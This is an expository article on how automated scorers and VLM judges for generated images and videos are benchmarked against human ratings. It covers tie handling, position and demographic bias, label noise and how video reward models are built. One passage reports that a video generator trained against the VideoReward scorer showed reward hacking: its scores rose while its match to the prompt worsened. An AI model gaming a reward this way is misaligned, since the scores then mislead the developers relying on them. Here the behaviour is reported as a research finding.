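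How ties are treated can reverse a comparison between scorers. In predicting ratings of how well images match their prompts, HPS-v2.1 was more accurate than PickScore (70.1% to 64.6%) when Chen and colleagues left out ties, but less accurate (47.3% to 58.8%) when they counted ties as errors. *Ties Matter* recommends reporting both the share of the scorer's orderings that are correct and the share of people's orderings that the scorer reproduces. Together, these figures show whether low accuracy comes from ordering pairs wrongly or from scoring them as tied.

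### The GenAI-Bench results of 2024

*GenAI-Bench* used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, alongside the two correlation coefficients, to test scorers against its 28,800 image ratings.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 54.6% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
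| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| HPSv2 | 49.6% | 0.14 | 0.10 |

These results describe the scorers and generators of 2024. VQAScore led clearly, but its Pearson coefficient of 0.50 means that a linear fit to its scores explains only a quarter of the variance in the ratings. HPSv2's 49.6% is probably a little better than chance, because each pair has three possible outcomes, including a tie. If 10% of the pairs tied, random scores would get about 45%. HPSv2's correlations are also above zero, but barely.

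The raters in *GenAI-Bench* judged only how well an image matched its prompt, while preference models such as HPSv2 predict which image people like overall. HPSv2's annotators had instructions to prioritize an image's looks over its match to the prompt, so a model that learned their preferences faithfully would often disagree with the GenAI-Bench raters. HPSv2's results on GenAI-Bench therefore don't show that it was a bad preference model.

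Preference models are at a further disadvantage because the benchmark compares every image with every other image, including images for different prompts. The 9,600 images form about 46 million pairs, of which only 24,000, or one in 1,900, share a prompt. Almost every comparison therefore tests something like whether a cat matches its prompt better than a bicycle matches its own. Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable in this way, because it leaves the level of the scores for each prompt open. A preference model could order the six images for every prompt perfectly and still do badly in the table. VQAScore avoids this problem because a probability of "yes" means roughly the same thing for any prompt. So the table is a poor guide to which scorer would best choose among several images for one prompt.

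### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tests overall preference between two images for the same prompt, using much stronger generators. It contains 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. The prompts for that task came from five existing benchmarks, and the images came from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FLUX.

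The researchers filtered the pairs twice. First, nine VLM judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, who earned $85 an hour and did not know which generator had made each image, then rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators were more than four points apart, had no clear majority, or averaged close to the middle of the scale. About half of the annotated pairs remained. On the remaining text-to-image pairs, the annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time.

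These filters remove pairs that are easy for models and pairs that are hard for people, so the gap between human agreement and model accuracy is wider than it would be on randomly chosen pairs. The first filter also discards a pair whenever nearly all the judges agree, including when they are all wrong. The benchmark therefore mostly omits mistakes that all nine judges make, and a high score does not rule out such mistakes.

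The final test shows each judge every pair in both orders and counts both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first image gets 50%. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on the same pairs. The table combines the text-to-image accuracies from the two papers.

| Scorer or judge | Type | Hu and colleagues | Kan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Text–image similarity | 51.0% | |
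| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% | |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| VQAScore (on Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Question about the image | 58.3% | |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | VLM judge | 60.3% | |
| GPT-5.4 | VLM judge | | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | VLM judge | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VLM judge | | 70.8% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | VLM trained on preferences | | 72.0% |
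| Qwen3.5-397B | VLM judge | | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM judge | 74.4% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VLM judge | | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 74% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so the order of the top few rows is uncertain. CLIPScore is indistinguishable from guessing. VQAScore no longer leads PickScore as it did on GenAI-Bench, although this version of VQAScore runs on a different model.

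Kan and colleagues' figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.4% on text-to-image pairs and 74.9% on editing pairs, are identical to those Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may be the older model's results under a newer name. Wizwand's *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1%. It lists the same model at 78.9% with the method from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), in which a VLM writes and checks yes/no criteria for the prompt before choosing between the images. GPT-5 gains about as much, rising from 70.5% to 74.7%.

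*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still ranks Gemini 3 Pro first for text-to-image pairs in a table from October 2026. That model dates from November 2025, so the published figures probably understate how well the best current judges perform. But a newer version is not necessarily a better judge. GPT-5.4 scored three points lower than GPT-5, though the two teams used different instructions.

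Hu and colleagues concluded that preference models had fallen behind large general VLMs, and suggested that training on images from older generators was part of the reason. Later results suggest that preference training still helps when the base model is capable and explains its choice. RubricRM-Gen-9B, a fairly small model trained on about 32,000 preference pairs, comes within three points of Gemini 3 Pro. Its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 66.3% without this training. For each prompt, RubricRM-Gen-9B writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, grades both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and compares the weighted totals. If legible text has a weight of 0.5, composition 0.3 and lighting 0.2, an image with grades of 4, 2 and 3 totals 3.2 and narrowly loses to one with grades of 3, 4 and 3, which totals 3.3.

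#### How much of the error is in the labels

Disagreement among annotators limits how often any scorer can be expected to match their votes. If every pair of images splits people 78 to 22, as ImageReward's agreement rate implies, a scorer that always picks the majority's favourite will match a single annotator's vote only 78% of the time.

Kan and colleagues also found mistakes in the other GenAI-Bench, the one with public votes, where some entries had the wrong images or the wrong preference label. Three experts judged the pairs again, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. On the cleaned set, HPSv3's agreement with the labels rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%. Some of that rise comes from dropping close calls rather than errors, but about ten points of apparent scorer error were due as much to the labels as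 to the scorers.

Even with clean labels, a judge's accuracy depends on how similar the images are. In more than half of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, both outputs come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of text-to-image pairs from the same generator and 79.7% of pairs from different generators. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in each of the five best judges. A developer who uses a judge to pick one of several outputs from the same generator should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

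### Comparing two images or grading each alone

A VLM judge can compare two images directly or grade each separately, with the higher grade winning. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models both ways. On text-to-image pairs from GenAI-Bench (apparently the version with public votes, since it includes ties and edited images), Qwen3-VL 8B matched people's choices 49.1% of the time when grading images separately and 60.5% when comparing them. Comparison also raised agreement from 50.7% to 61.9% for InternVL 3.5 8B, and from 58.3% to 83.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B on EditScore-Bench, a set of image-editing pairs.

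Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to keep a steady standard across separate grades. They ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same inputs and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently the same image won. On GenAI-Bench, alpha was 0.73 for separate grades and 0.86 for comparisons. On GEdit-Bench, a harder set of editing tasks, alpha was 0.52 for separate grades and 0.66 for comparisons. Even the comparisons fell just short of 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends for tentative conclusions.

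Ties probably explain part of the gain too. A coin toss would get 50% of pairs with a clear winner, so an accuracy of 49.1% suggests that many images received equal grades and that these counted as misses. Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a related test, in which the judge compared two images and could call a tie. It called a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs for which people had a favourite, and was right on about 89% of the rest. Without the tie option, its accuracy on pairs with a favourite rose from 54.9% to 83.9%. If its other choices stayed the same, roughly three quarters of the forced ones were correct, so the judge could often pick the preferred image in pairs it had called ties.

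A model's score depends a good deal on the exact test procedure. For Qwen3-VL 8B on what appears to be the same benchmark, Bai and colleagues list 55.1% and Kan and colleagues list 63.3%. Including the two figures from GenArena, the model's scores span 14 points.

Separate grades remain useful because some training methods need a score for each image. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to write yes/no criteria for each case, check the image against them and give a grade. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose from 59.4% to 67.9%, though they excluded tied pairs for models that grade images separately. They found that a Bradley–Terry-style reward pushed grades towards the two ends of the scale, because a wider gap between two images' grades always earned more reward, even when the order was already right. They replaced it with a reward that stops growing once the gap reaches a set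 margin. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so it would not have revealed the problem.

#### Agreement with a public leaderboard

Li and colleagues then checked whether comparisons also give a better ranking of whole models. They tested seven image-editing models on prompts from GEdit-Bench and used the public votes on LMArena as the standard.

| Editing model | Rank by public votes | Rank by separate grades | Rank by comparisons |
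|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bagel | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises such a table. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

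The squared differences add up to 36 for separate grades, giving $\rho = 0.36$, and to 8 for comparisons, giving $\rho = 0.86$.

The improvement is large, but it supports comparisons less strongly than the accuracy figures do. The separate grades came from GPT-4.1, some of them taken from other teams' papers, while the comparisons came from Qwen3-VL 8B, so the judge changed along with the method. The correlations also cover only seven models, and leaving out GPT Image 1 alone would raise the one for separate grades from 0.36 to 0.54.

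### From single images to whole generators

A judge can be mediocre on single pairs and still produce a good ranking. GenArena uses Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge for its main leaderboard, and that model agreed with people on 68.1% of ordinary editing pairs. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with LMArena's.

Averaging over many prompts can let a noisy scorer rank two generators correctly. Suppose that people prefer generator A to generator B on 60% of prompts, and that the scorer gives A the higher score on 55%. On a single prompt, the scorer is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The chance that it ranks the two generators incorrectly is about 16% over 100 prompts and less than 0.1% over 1,000.

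Now suppose the scorer overrates glossy lighting, which only B produces, and so favours A on just 48% of prompts. It will rank B first about 90% of the time over 1,000 prompts and almost every time over 10,000, so a larger test makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Real judges seem to repeat many of their errors. Hu and colleagues asked several VLMs to judge the same pairs up to nine times and took the majority verdict. Voting improved the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point and didn't improve the Qwen3-VL models. If most of the mistakes had been random, voting would have removed far more of them. Repeated errors may not distort a ranking, because they don't always favour one generator, but more sampling won't reveal whether they do.

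Pair accuracy is a loose guide to how well a judge ranks generators. On tasks that combine several reference images, GenArena's judge agreed with people on 66.3% of pairs, nearly the same as for ordinary edits, but its ranking of generators had a correlation of only 0.50 with LMArena's. Li and colleagues attribute this to LMArena's simpler prompts, which is plausible, though a bias towards particular models would produce the same result.

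### Blind spots and biases

#### Word order and ambiguity

CLIP's limited sensitivity to word order is the best-known flaw, and CLIP-based preference models start from the same networks. CLIP encodes image and text separately, while VQAScore uses a model that processes them together, so the image can affect how the model interprets the question and vice versa. *GenAI-Bench* attributes VQAScore's better results partly to this difference.

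Some prompts are ambiguous. In "a man photographing a woman with an umbrella", either person may have the umbrella. If a scorer follows one reading and a rater follows the other, the test records an error even though both readings are reasonable.

#### Counting, small details and knowledge

Newer VLMs still have trouble with detail. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 difficult prompts for *GenOlympiad*, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. They found that VLMs often give wrong answers when asked directly for a count, so they use software to draw a box around each die, a VLM to check whether the boxes fit, and an ordinary program to count the boxes and add up the numbers. For easy questions, such as whether the photo shows many dice, a single direct answer agreed with people 94.7% of the time.

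If the boxes still don't fit after several attempts, the procedure leaves the task out of the generator's score. This avoids unreliable marks but may favour weak generators, since illegible text and tangled objects can keep the boxes from fitting.

Judges are also less accurate when the right picture depends on background knowledge. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) breaks down the text-to-image results by prompt source. Accuracy was lowest on WISE, a set of prompts that require world knowledge, where the judges scored between 47% and 66%. Without that knowledge, a judge has to choose between the images by how they look.

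#### The position and format of an answer

The order of two images can matter more to a VLM judge than their content. Chen and colleagues tested judges with the better image shown first, then repeated the test with it shown second. When judging which image better matched the prompt, InternVL-Chat 1.5 was right 75.8% of the time with the better image first and 34.8% with it second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite bias, at 31.1% and 73.0%. Averaged over both orders, their accuracies were 55.3% and 52.1%, so testing in only one order would have made either model look much better or much worse than it was.

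Both are open models, from 2023 and 2024. Researchers now commonly control for position bias rather than assume it has gone away. GenArena runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This stops position bias from deciding the result, but it doubles the work and leaves some comparisons without a winner.

Judges can also respond to the form of an answer. Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes reasoning problems that a model may answer in text alone or with images added. GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with images, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the same tendency, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

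#### Safety and style

Preference models learn mainly to judge looks and prompt match, and they can choose the wrong image when another criterion matters more. In Chen and colleagues' test of image quality, which used blurred pictures and distorted faces and limbs, HPS-v2.1 chose the better image 93.5% of the time, leaving out ties. In the safety test, HPS-v2.1 chose the safe image only 41.3% of the time, PickScore 42.2% and ImageReward 38.7%, so all three favoured the unsafe image more often than not.

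This may be because of how the researchers built the safety pairs. For some, they removed the most toxic words from a prompt and generated a milder picture. For others, they painted over the offensive part of an image. A scorer that rewards vivid, natural pictures won't necessarily rate the milder or retouched one higher. Its score may even predict visual appeal fairly well, which is a reason not to use it as a safety check.

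A scorer that favors polished images can misrank them when the user wants something plain. *aas benchmark 2*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes prompts that create this conflict. One ordinary prompt describes a toilet in a bathroom stall, and a second version asks for the same scene without light, shadow, depth or texture. The dataset records HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward scores for the images. For the second version, a scorer that follows the prompt should rank the flat image higher, while one that mostly rewards rich lighting will rank it lower. Su and colleagues found that preference training made HPSv3 worse at matching descriptions to a fixed image, which suggests that this concern is justified.

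#### Demographic groups

Chen and colleagues also tested whether scores change with the apparent identity of the person in a picture. They took images of people in 80 occupations and edited them to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion. Each judge scored how well the person fitted the occupation. An unbiased judge would give all versions the same score, so they measured the share of pairs whose scores differed by less than a set threshold. They ran a similar test for 60 fields of study.

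PickScore passed on 31.0% of pairs, ImageReward on 40.9% and HPS-v2.1 on 55.0%. GPT-4o passed on 65.8% and GPT-4 with vision on 79.0%. Preference models' scores evidently shift when an edit is meant to change only the person's apparent identity, though the edit can alter other things too. The figures do not show which groups score higher or lower.

A judge that barely distinguishes between images can also score well on this measure. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest pass rate, 83.7%, but was right on only 50.8% of the prompt-match pairs, even without ties. The gap between the two kinds of scorer is smaller on a second measure, which compares the spread of a judge's scores with their average. HPS-v2.1 gets 77.9 out of 100 on it and GPT-4o gets 82.5, though PickScore remains low at 66.5.

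### Images that nobody made for the scorer

The generators in these benchmarks produced their images without regard to the scorers under test. The benchmarks therefore suit a developer who wants to compare finished generators, but a scorer's rare flaws barely affect its measured accuracy. Suppose a certain texture makes a scorer wildly overrate an image, and one image in 100 has it. About 2% of random pairs will include an image with the texture, so the scorer can get all of those pairs wrong and still reach 98% accuracy. If a developer then trains a generator to raise that score, the texture may appear in most of the generator's images, and the 98% figure would no longer apply to them.

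## Human ratings and scorers for video

A person can take in an image at a glance but has to watch a video from start to finish, so human judgments of video are slow to collect. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge each of 182,000 pairs of clips to train VideoReward, a preference model for video. The clips lasted three to six seconds. If they averaged five, having three annotators watch every pair once would take about 1,500 hours in total, not counting replays or the time spent choosing an answer.

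Raters also have more to judge in a video than in an image. A cup can change shape as it moves, a hand can pass through a table, a character can return from a cut with a different face, and speech can fall out of sync with the lips. A video can do well on one of these and badly on another, so recent datasets usually collect separate ratings for several qualities.

### Why averaging over frames misses motion

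The simplest way to score a video is to run an image scorer $s$ on its frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and take the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s(f_t)$$

Like VQAScore on video, this method ignores the order of the frames. It also gives still clips an advantage, because each blurred frame lowers the score of a clip with real movement, and one attractive picture repeated for five seconds scores as high as the picture itself.

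Errors that exist only between frames cost nothing at all. *Generated people can have unstable body proportions, sudden bursts of speed and jitter even when each frame looks photorealistic*, according to *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark for human movement. It reconstructs a three-dimensional body from the video and checks for extra limbs, bones that change length, impossible joint angles, body parts that pass through each other, impossible speeds and jerky motion. For all but bone length, the score depends on how often a fault occurs, how severe it is and how long it lasts:

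$$\text{score} = 100\,(1 - 0.5\,\text{frequency} - 0.3\,\text{severity} - 0.2\,\text{persistence})$$

Suppose that 12 of a clip's 120 frames show an impossible joint angle with an average severity of 0.5. If the 12 frames are consecutive, frequency and persistence are both 0.1 and the score is 78. If they are scattered one at a time, persistence is close to zero and the score is just under 80. The method depends on the reconstruction, so an error in fitting the body can look like an error in the video.

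An image scorer can still help if it ranks images in the right order. In *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026) present RBench, a benchmark of generated robot videos, for which they look for sudden drops in image quality between consecutive frames. They also track points on the robot and subtract camera movement, so a smooth clip in which the robot barely moves gets a low motion score.

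Sound adds another kind of timing error. In *AVBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained scorers to detect such errors using real clips of people that they had deliberately damaged. They shifted the audio by 0.2 to 3 seconds, changed its pitch or speed, or added sounds that did not fit the scene. In other examples, they changed a few words of the clip's description. The scorers learned from 100,000 examples for each pairing of audio, video and text to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the two matched. As in VQAScore, the probability of "yes" is the score. This avoids the cost of human labels, but the scorers learn to detect faults the researchers chose, which may differ from those that generators produce.

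VBench (2023) was an early attempt to cover this variety. It scores videos on 16 dimensions, half for video quality and half for the match to the prompt, and combines them into a total score. Its developers compared the scores on each dimension with human preferences, using early generators. The total score now separates generators poorly. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports totals of 79.4 for LaVie, a 2023 generator, and 80.4 for a small version of Wan2.1, from 2025.

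### VideoReward and its pairs

Liu and colleagues built their dataset because existing ones contained mostly short, low-resolution clips from early generators. They collected 16,000 prompts about people, animals, food, vehicles and other subjects, and ran them through 12 generators, from Gen2 (June 2023) to Kling 1.5 (September 2024). This produced 108,000 videos, which they paired by prompt.

For each pair, three annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on each of three criteria. Visual quality covered what a viewer could judge from still frames, such as clarity and detail. Motion quality covered stability, natural movement and whether anything moved much. Text alignment covered the match to the prompt, including requested actions and camera movements. When the annotators disagreed, a reviewer decided the label. The annotators also graded every video from 1 to 5.

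#### A Bradley–Terry model with ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner, so a model trained with it learns nothing from ties and may score two equally good videos far apart. Liu and colleagues found this happening often. They switched to an extension that the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. If $d$ is the score of video A minus the score of video B, then

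$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \ln\theta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \ln\theta)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant $\theta$ sets how common ties are. At $\theta = 1$ there are none, and the ordinary model returns. Liu and colleagues used $\theta = 5$. Two videos with equal scores then have a 67% chance of a tie, and each has a 17% chance of winning. With a lead of 3, A wins with a probability of 80%, a tie has 19% and B has 1%. The loss for a tied pair is lowest when the scores are equal, so training pulls them together.

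They tested the change on VideoGen-RewardBench, a separate set of 26,457 pairs made from 4,923 videos by 12 generators. With tie calibration, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion. For overall preference, it rose only from 61.2% to 61.5%. On pairs with a clear winner, the two versions were about equally accurate.

The motion figures are misleadingly high. Random scores reached 59.1% because the calibration could label every pair a tie. This implies that annotators saw no winner on motion in about 59% of pairs, and that the ordinary model, at 59.4%, did barely better than calling every pair a tie.

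#### Pairs or grades

The same annotators had supplied both choices and grades, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two as training data. They trained one model to predict the 1-to-5 grades by regression with a squared-error loss, and another on the choices with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained on choices was more accurate on held-out pairs at every training set size they tried. Their explanation is that two videos can both deserve a 4 even when one is visibly better, and only the choice records the difference.

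On VideoGen-RewardBench, the model trained on choices had its largest advantage over the regression model on motion, where it picked the winner 73.5% of the time, compared with 65.6%. For text alignment, the gap was less than one point. When ties were counted, the regression model did slightly better on visual quality and motion, presumably because it had learned something about ties from equal grades. The test consists of choices, which suits a model trained on choices. A developer who needs an absolute grade for a single video would need a different test.

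#### Keeping the prompt out of the visual score

Many scorers built on vision-language models read the video and the prompt and compute all their scores from the last token, the final unit of the input. The same video can then get a different visual-quality score with a different prompt. VideoReward prevents this by using a separate token for each score. Its underlying model processes the input from left to right, and each token can use only what comes before it. The visual-quality and motion tokens come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect them. The text-alignment token comes after the prompt.

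This made little difference to accuracy. Motion accuracy on pairs with a winner rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, while visual-quality accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.7%. Changing the prompt no longer changes the visual-quality score, but the score also cannot allow for a prompt that asks for grainy, badly lit footage.

#### Accuracy on old and new videos

The finished scorer was also compared with three others on GenAI-Bench (the version with public votes), whose clips are mostly older, smaller and about two seconds long. The table gives each scorer's accuracy on pairs with a winner.

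| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

VideoScore was trained mainly on clips from early generators. It was about as accurate as VideoReward on the older clips and no better than chance on the newer ones. VideoReward's result on the older clips is less reassuring than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used only its text-alignment score there, judging that the clips differed too much in looks and motion from its training data. The three columns on the right also favour VideoReward, because VideoScore and VisionReward had no separate scores for the three qualities, so Liu and colleagues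 used each model's general score for all three.

### Training a generator with VideoReward

Liu and colleagues then used VideoReward to train an internal video generator with one billion parameters. VideoReward picked the better video in each pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the generator to favour the chosen video over the rejected one more strongly than its starting version did. A coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the generator can move from that version.

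A video generator of this kind starts from noise and removes it in steps. Adapting an existing DPO method to it gives a coefficient that depends on the noise level $t$, which runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise:

$$\beta_t = \beta\,(1 - t)^2$$

At $t = 0.9$, the restraint has 1% of its full strength, so the generator can change most at the noisiest steps. Liu and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant $\beta$. The middle columns show how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's video above the original generator's on prompts from the public VideoGen-Eval collection.

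| Generator | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| Trained with varying $\beta_t$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Trained with constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

With the varying coefficient, the videos improved in looks and motion, but for most prompts they matched the text less closely than the original model's videos did. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The loss was easy to see because they scored the three qualities separately, and a combined score might have hidden it.

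The constant coefficient improved all three scores, but these win rates come from the same scorer that chose the training pairs. They show that training raised the scores it was meant to raise, not that the videos improved. The VBench score, which was not used in training, rose by only 0.22 points, and its quality component fell slightly. A human comparison with the starting version on the VideoGen-Eval prompts was a more useful check, and it confirmed the improvement. Two annotators judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements.

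Liu and colleagues report that too much further training badly damaged the quality of the videos even as particular scores improved. They limited the damage with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also warn that VideoReward's scores can stay high while people see a marked decline in quality, so a developer cannot rely on them to decide when to stop training.

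### Scorers that explain their grades

VideoReward returns three scores without an explanation. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis before it grades a video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment, and consistency with physics and common sense. Its dataset contains 27,168 videos from more than 20 generators. Most prompts have about ten videos of varied quality, which helps annotators keep a steady standard. Fifteen annotators graded the videos and wrote short comments, for example that the second requested action was missing.

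Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic, expanded the comments into full explanations and gave its own grades without seeing the human ones. If the two grades were at most one point apart, the researchers kept the human grade. If they were two points apart, the researchers averaged them, and if the gap was larger, the model tried again. In a check of 14,853 grades, 14% differed by exactly two points, so a noticeable share of the "human" grades are partly the model's.

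On 500 held-out videos, VideoScore2 matched the recorded grade exactly 44.4% of the time and came within one point 90.8% of the time. Coming within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. If all five grades were equally common, a scorer that always answered 3 would pass it 60% of the time. The training may also encourage safe answers, since it gave partial credit for grades that were off by one and none if any grade was off by two.

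#### Labels from checklists

Zhang and colleagues had models produce all 88,044 training labels for FIRM-Video, which cover 29,348 videos. To grade how well a video follows its prompt, one model splits the prompt into yes/no requirements and weights them by importance. Another model checks whether the video meets each requirement, and the grade reflects the weighted share met.

Physical and common-sense errors need a different procedure, because the prompt may not mention the thing that goes wrong. One model lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, a second writes questions about each item, and a third looks for violations. Each item's score is the share of its questions that reveal no violation. For example, if one of four questions about a dog reveals a violation and none about its jump does, the dog scores 0.75, the jump scores 1, and the video scores 0.875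 with equal weights. Scoring by item keeps a crowded scene from losing points merely because more questions are asked about it.

Running all these models on every video is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the resulting grades and explanations directly from eight frames. They tested it on 250 videos that human experts had graded, settling disagreements by discussion. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.78 points on average, compared with 1.33 for its base model, 1.08 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched the experts' exactly 42% of the time and were within one point 84% of the time.

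Much of FIRM-Video's lead over the general models seems to come from using the scale as the experts did. On physical and common-sense errors, GPT-5 was off by 1.66 points and FIRM-Video by 0.86. But their rank correlations with the experts, which depend only on the order of the videos, were close, at 0.49 and 0.53, and Gemini's was 0.54. FIRM-Video would therefore help a developer who needs grades with a consistent meaning much more than one who only needs to rank videos. On MJ-Bench-Video, a separate set of human preferences between pairs of videos, Gemini scored higher overall than FIRM-Video, 33.1 to 27.8.

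Zhang and colleagues also used FIRM-Video to choose the best of eight videos per prompt. For three generators, this raised the VBench total score by 1.1 to 2.0 points over a random choice. The improvement was measured with VBench, not human ratings, so the experiment does not show whether people would have noticed the difference.

### Some qualities are harder to score than others

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well both people and scorers judge each quality. It tested 14 generators on multi-shot videos, using scripts that specify when to cut, how to join the shots and how to move the camera. Five computer-vision researchers graded 780 of the videos on 11 qualities.

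The first column of figures below gives the reliability of the five annotators' average grade, measured by an intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means all the variation in the averages comes from real differences between videos, and 0 means it is all noise. The other columns give the rank correlation between the automated scores and the human averages, first for single videos and then for the 14 generators.

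| Quality | Reliability of human average | Scorer agreement, single videos | Scorer agreement, generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Technical quality | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Amount of motion | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Match to scripted content | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Type of transition | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Timing of cuts | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
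| Camera control | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of people and objects | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Consistency of background | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of faces | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

People and scorers agree best on matters that have a definite answer, such as whether a dissolve took place. Appearance is harder for both to judge. The 0.68 for aesthetics is the reliability of five people's averaged grades. By the standard conversion, one annotator's grade has a reliability of only about 0.30, so a dataset with a single aesthetic grade per video would be very noisy.

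For physical plausibility, by contrast, the human averages are reasonably reliable. A perfect scorer could reach a correlation of nearly 0.9 with them, but the actual scorer, a Qwen model that works through a checklist of possible faults, reached only 0.31. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the scorer. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a VLM judge from another company, and the two judges' scores for single videos had a correlation of just 0.26. Averaged over many videos, the Qwen scores still separated the generators fairly well, at 0.66, so they are useful for comparing generators but a poor basis for choosing between two particular clips.

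Consistency scores can reward a video for never cutting, since a single shot has no changes between shots. MSBench therefore gives zero to a video with only one shot when the script asks for more. It also reports how many videos had enough shots to judge separately from how well those videos did. Veo 3.1 and a research system called MultiShotMaster have nearly the same combined score for background consistency, 73.3 and 72.9, but for different reasons. Veo produced enough shots to judge for only 82.6% of scripts and scored 88.7 on them, while MultiShotMaster did so for 99.4% but kept backgrounds less stable, scoring 73.3.

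### What a correlation over ten generators can hide

Benchmark papers often summarise their human validation with one correlation between the human and benchmark rankings of generators. For RBench, 30 people compared videos from ten generators, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the benchmark's.

| Generator | Human score | RBench score | Human rank | RBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
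| Wan 2.5 | 0.573 | 0.570 | 1 | 1 |
| Veo 3 | 0.540 | 0.563 | 2 | 3 |
| Hailuo v2 | 0.513 | 0.565 | 3 | 2 |
| Seedance 1.0 | 0.505 | 0.551 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 5 | 5 |
| DreamGen | 0.482 | 0.420 | 6 | 7 |
| LongCat-Video | 0.480 | 0.437 | 7 | 6 |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.378 | 0.399 | 8 | 8 |
| CogVideoX | 0.333 | 0.256 | 9 | 10 |
| LTX-Video | 0.246 | 0.344 | 10 | 9 |

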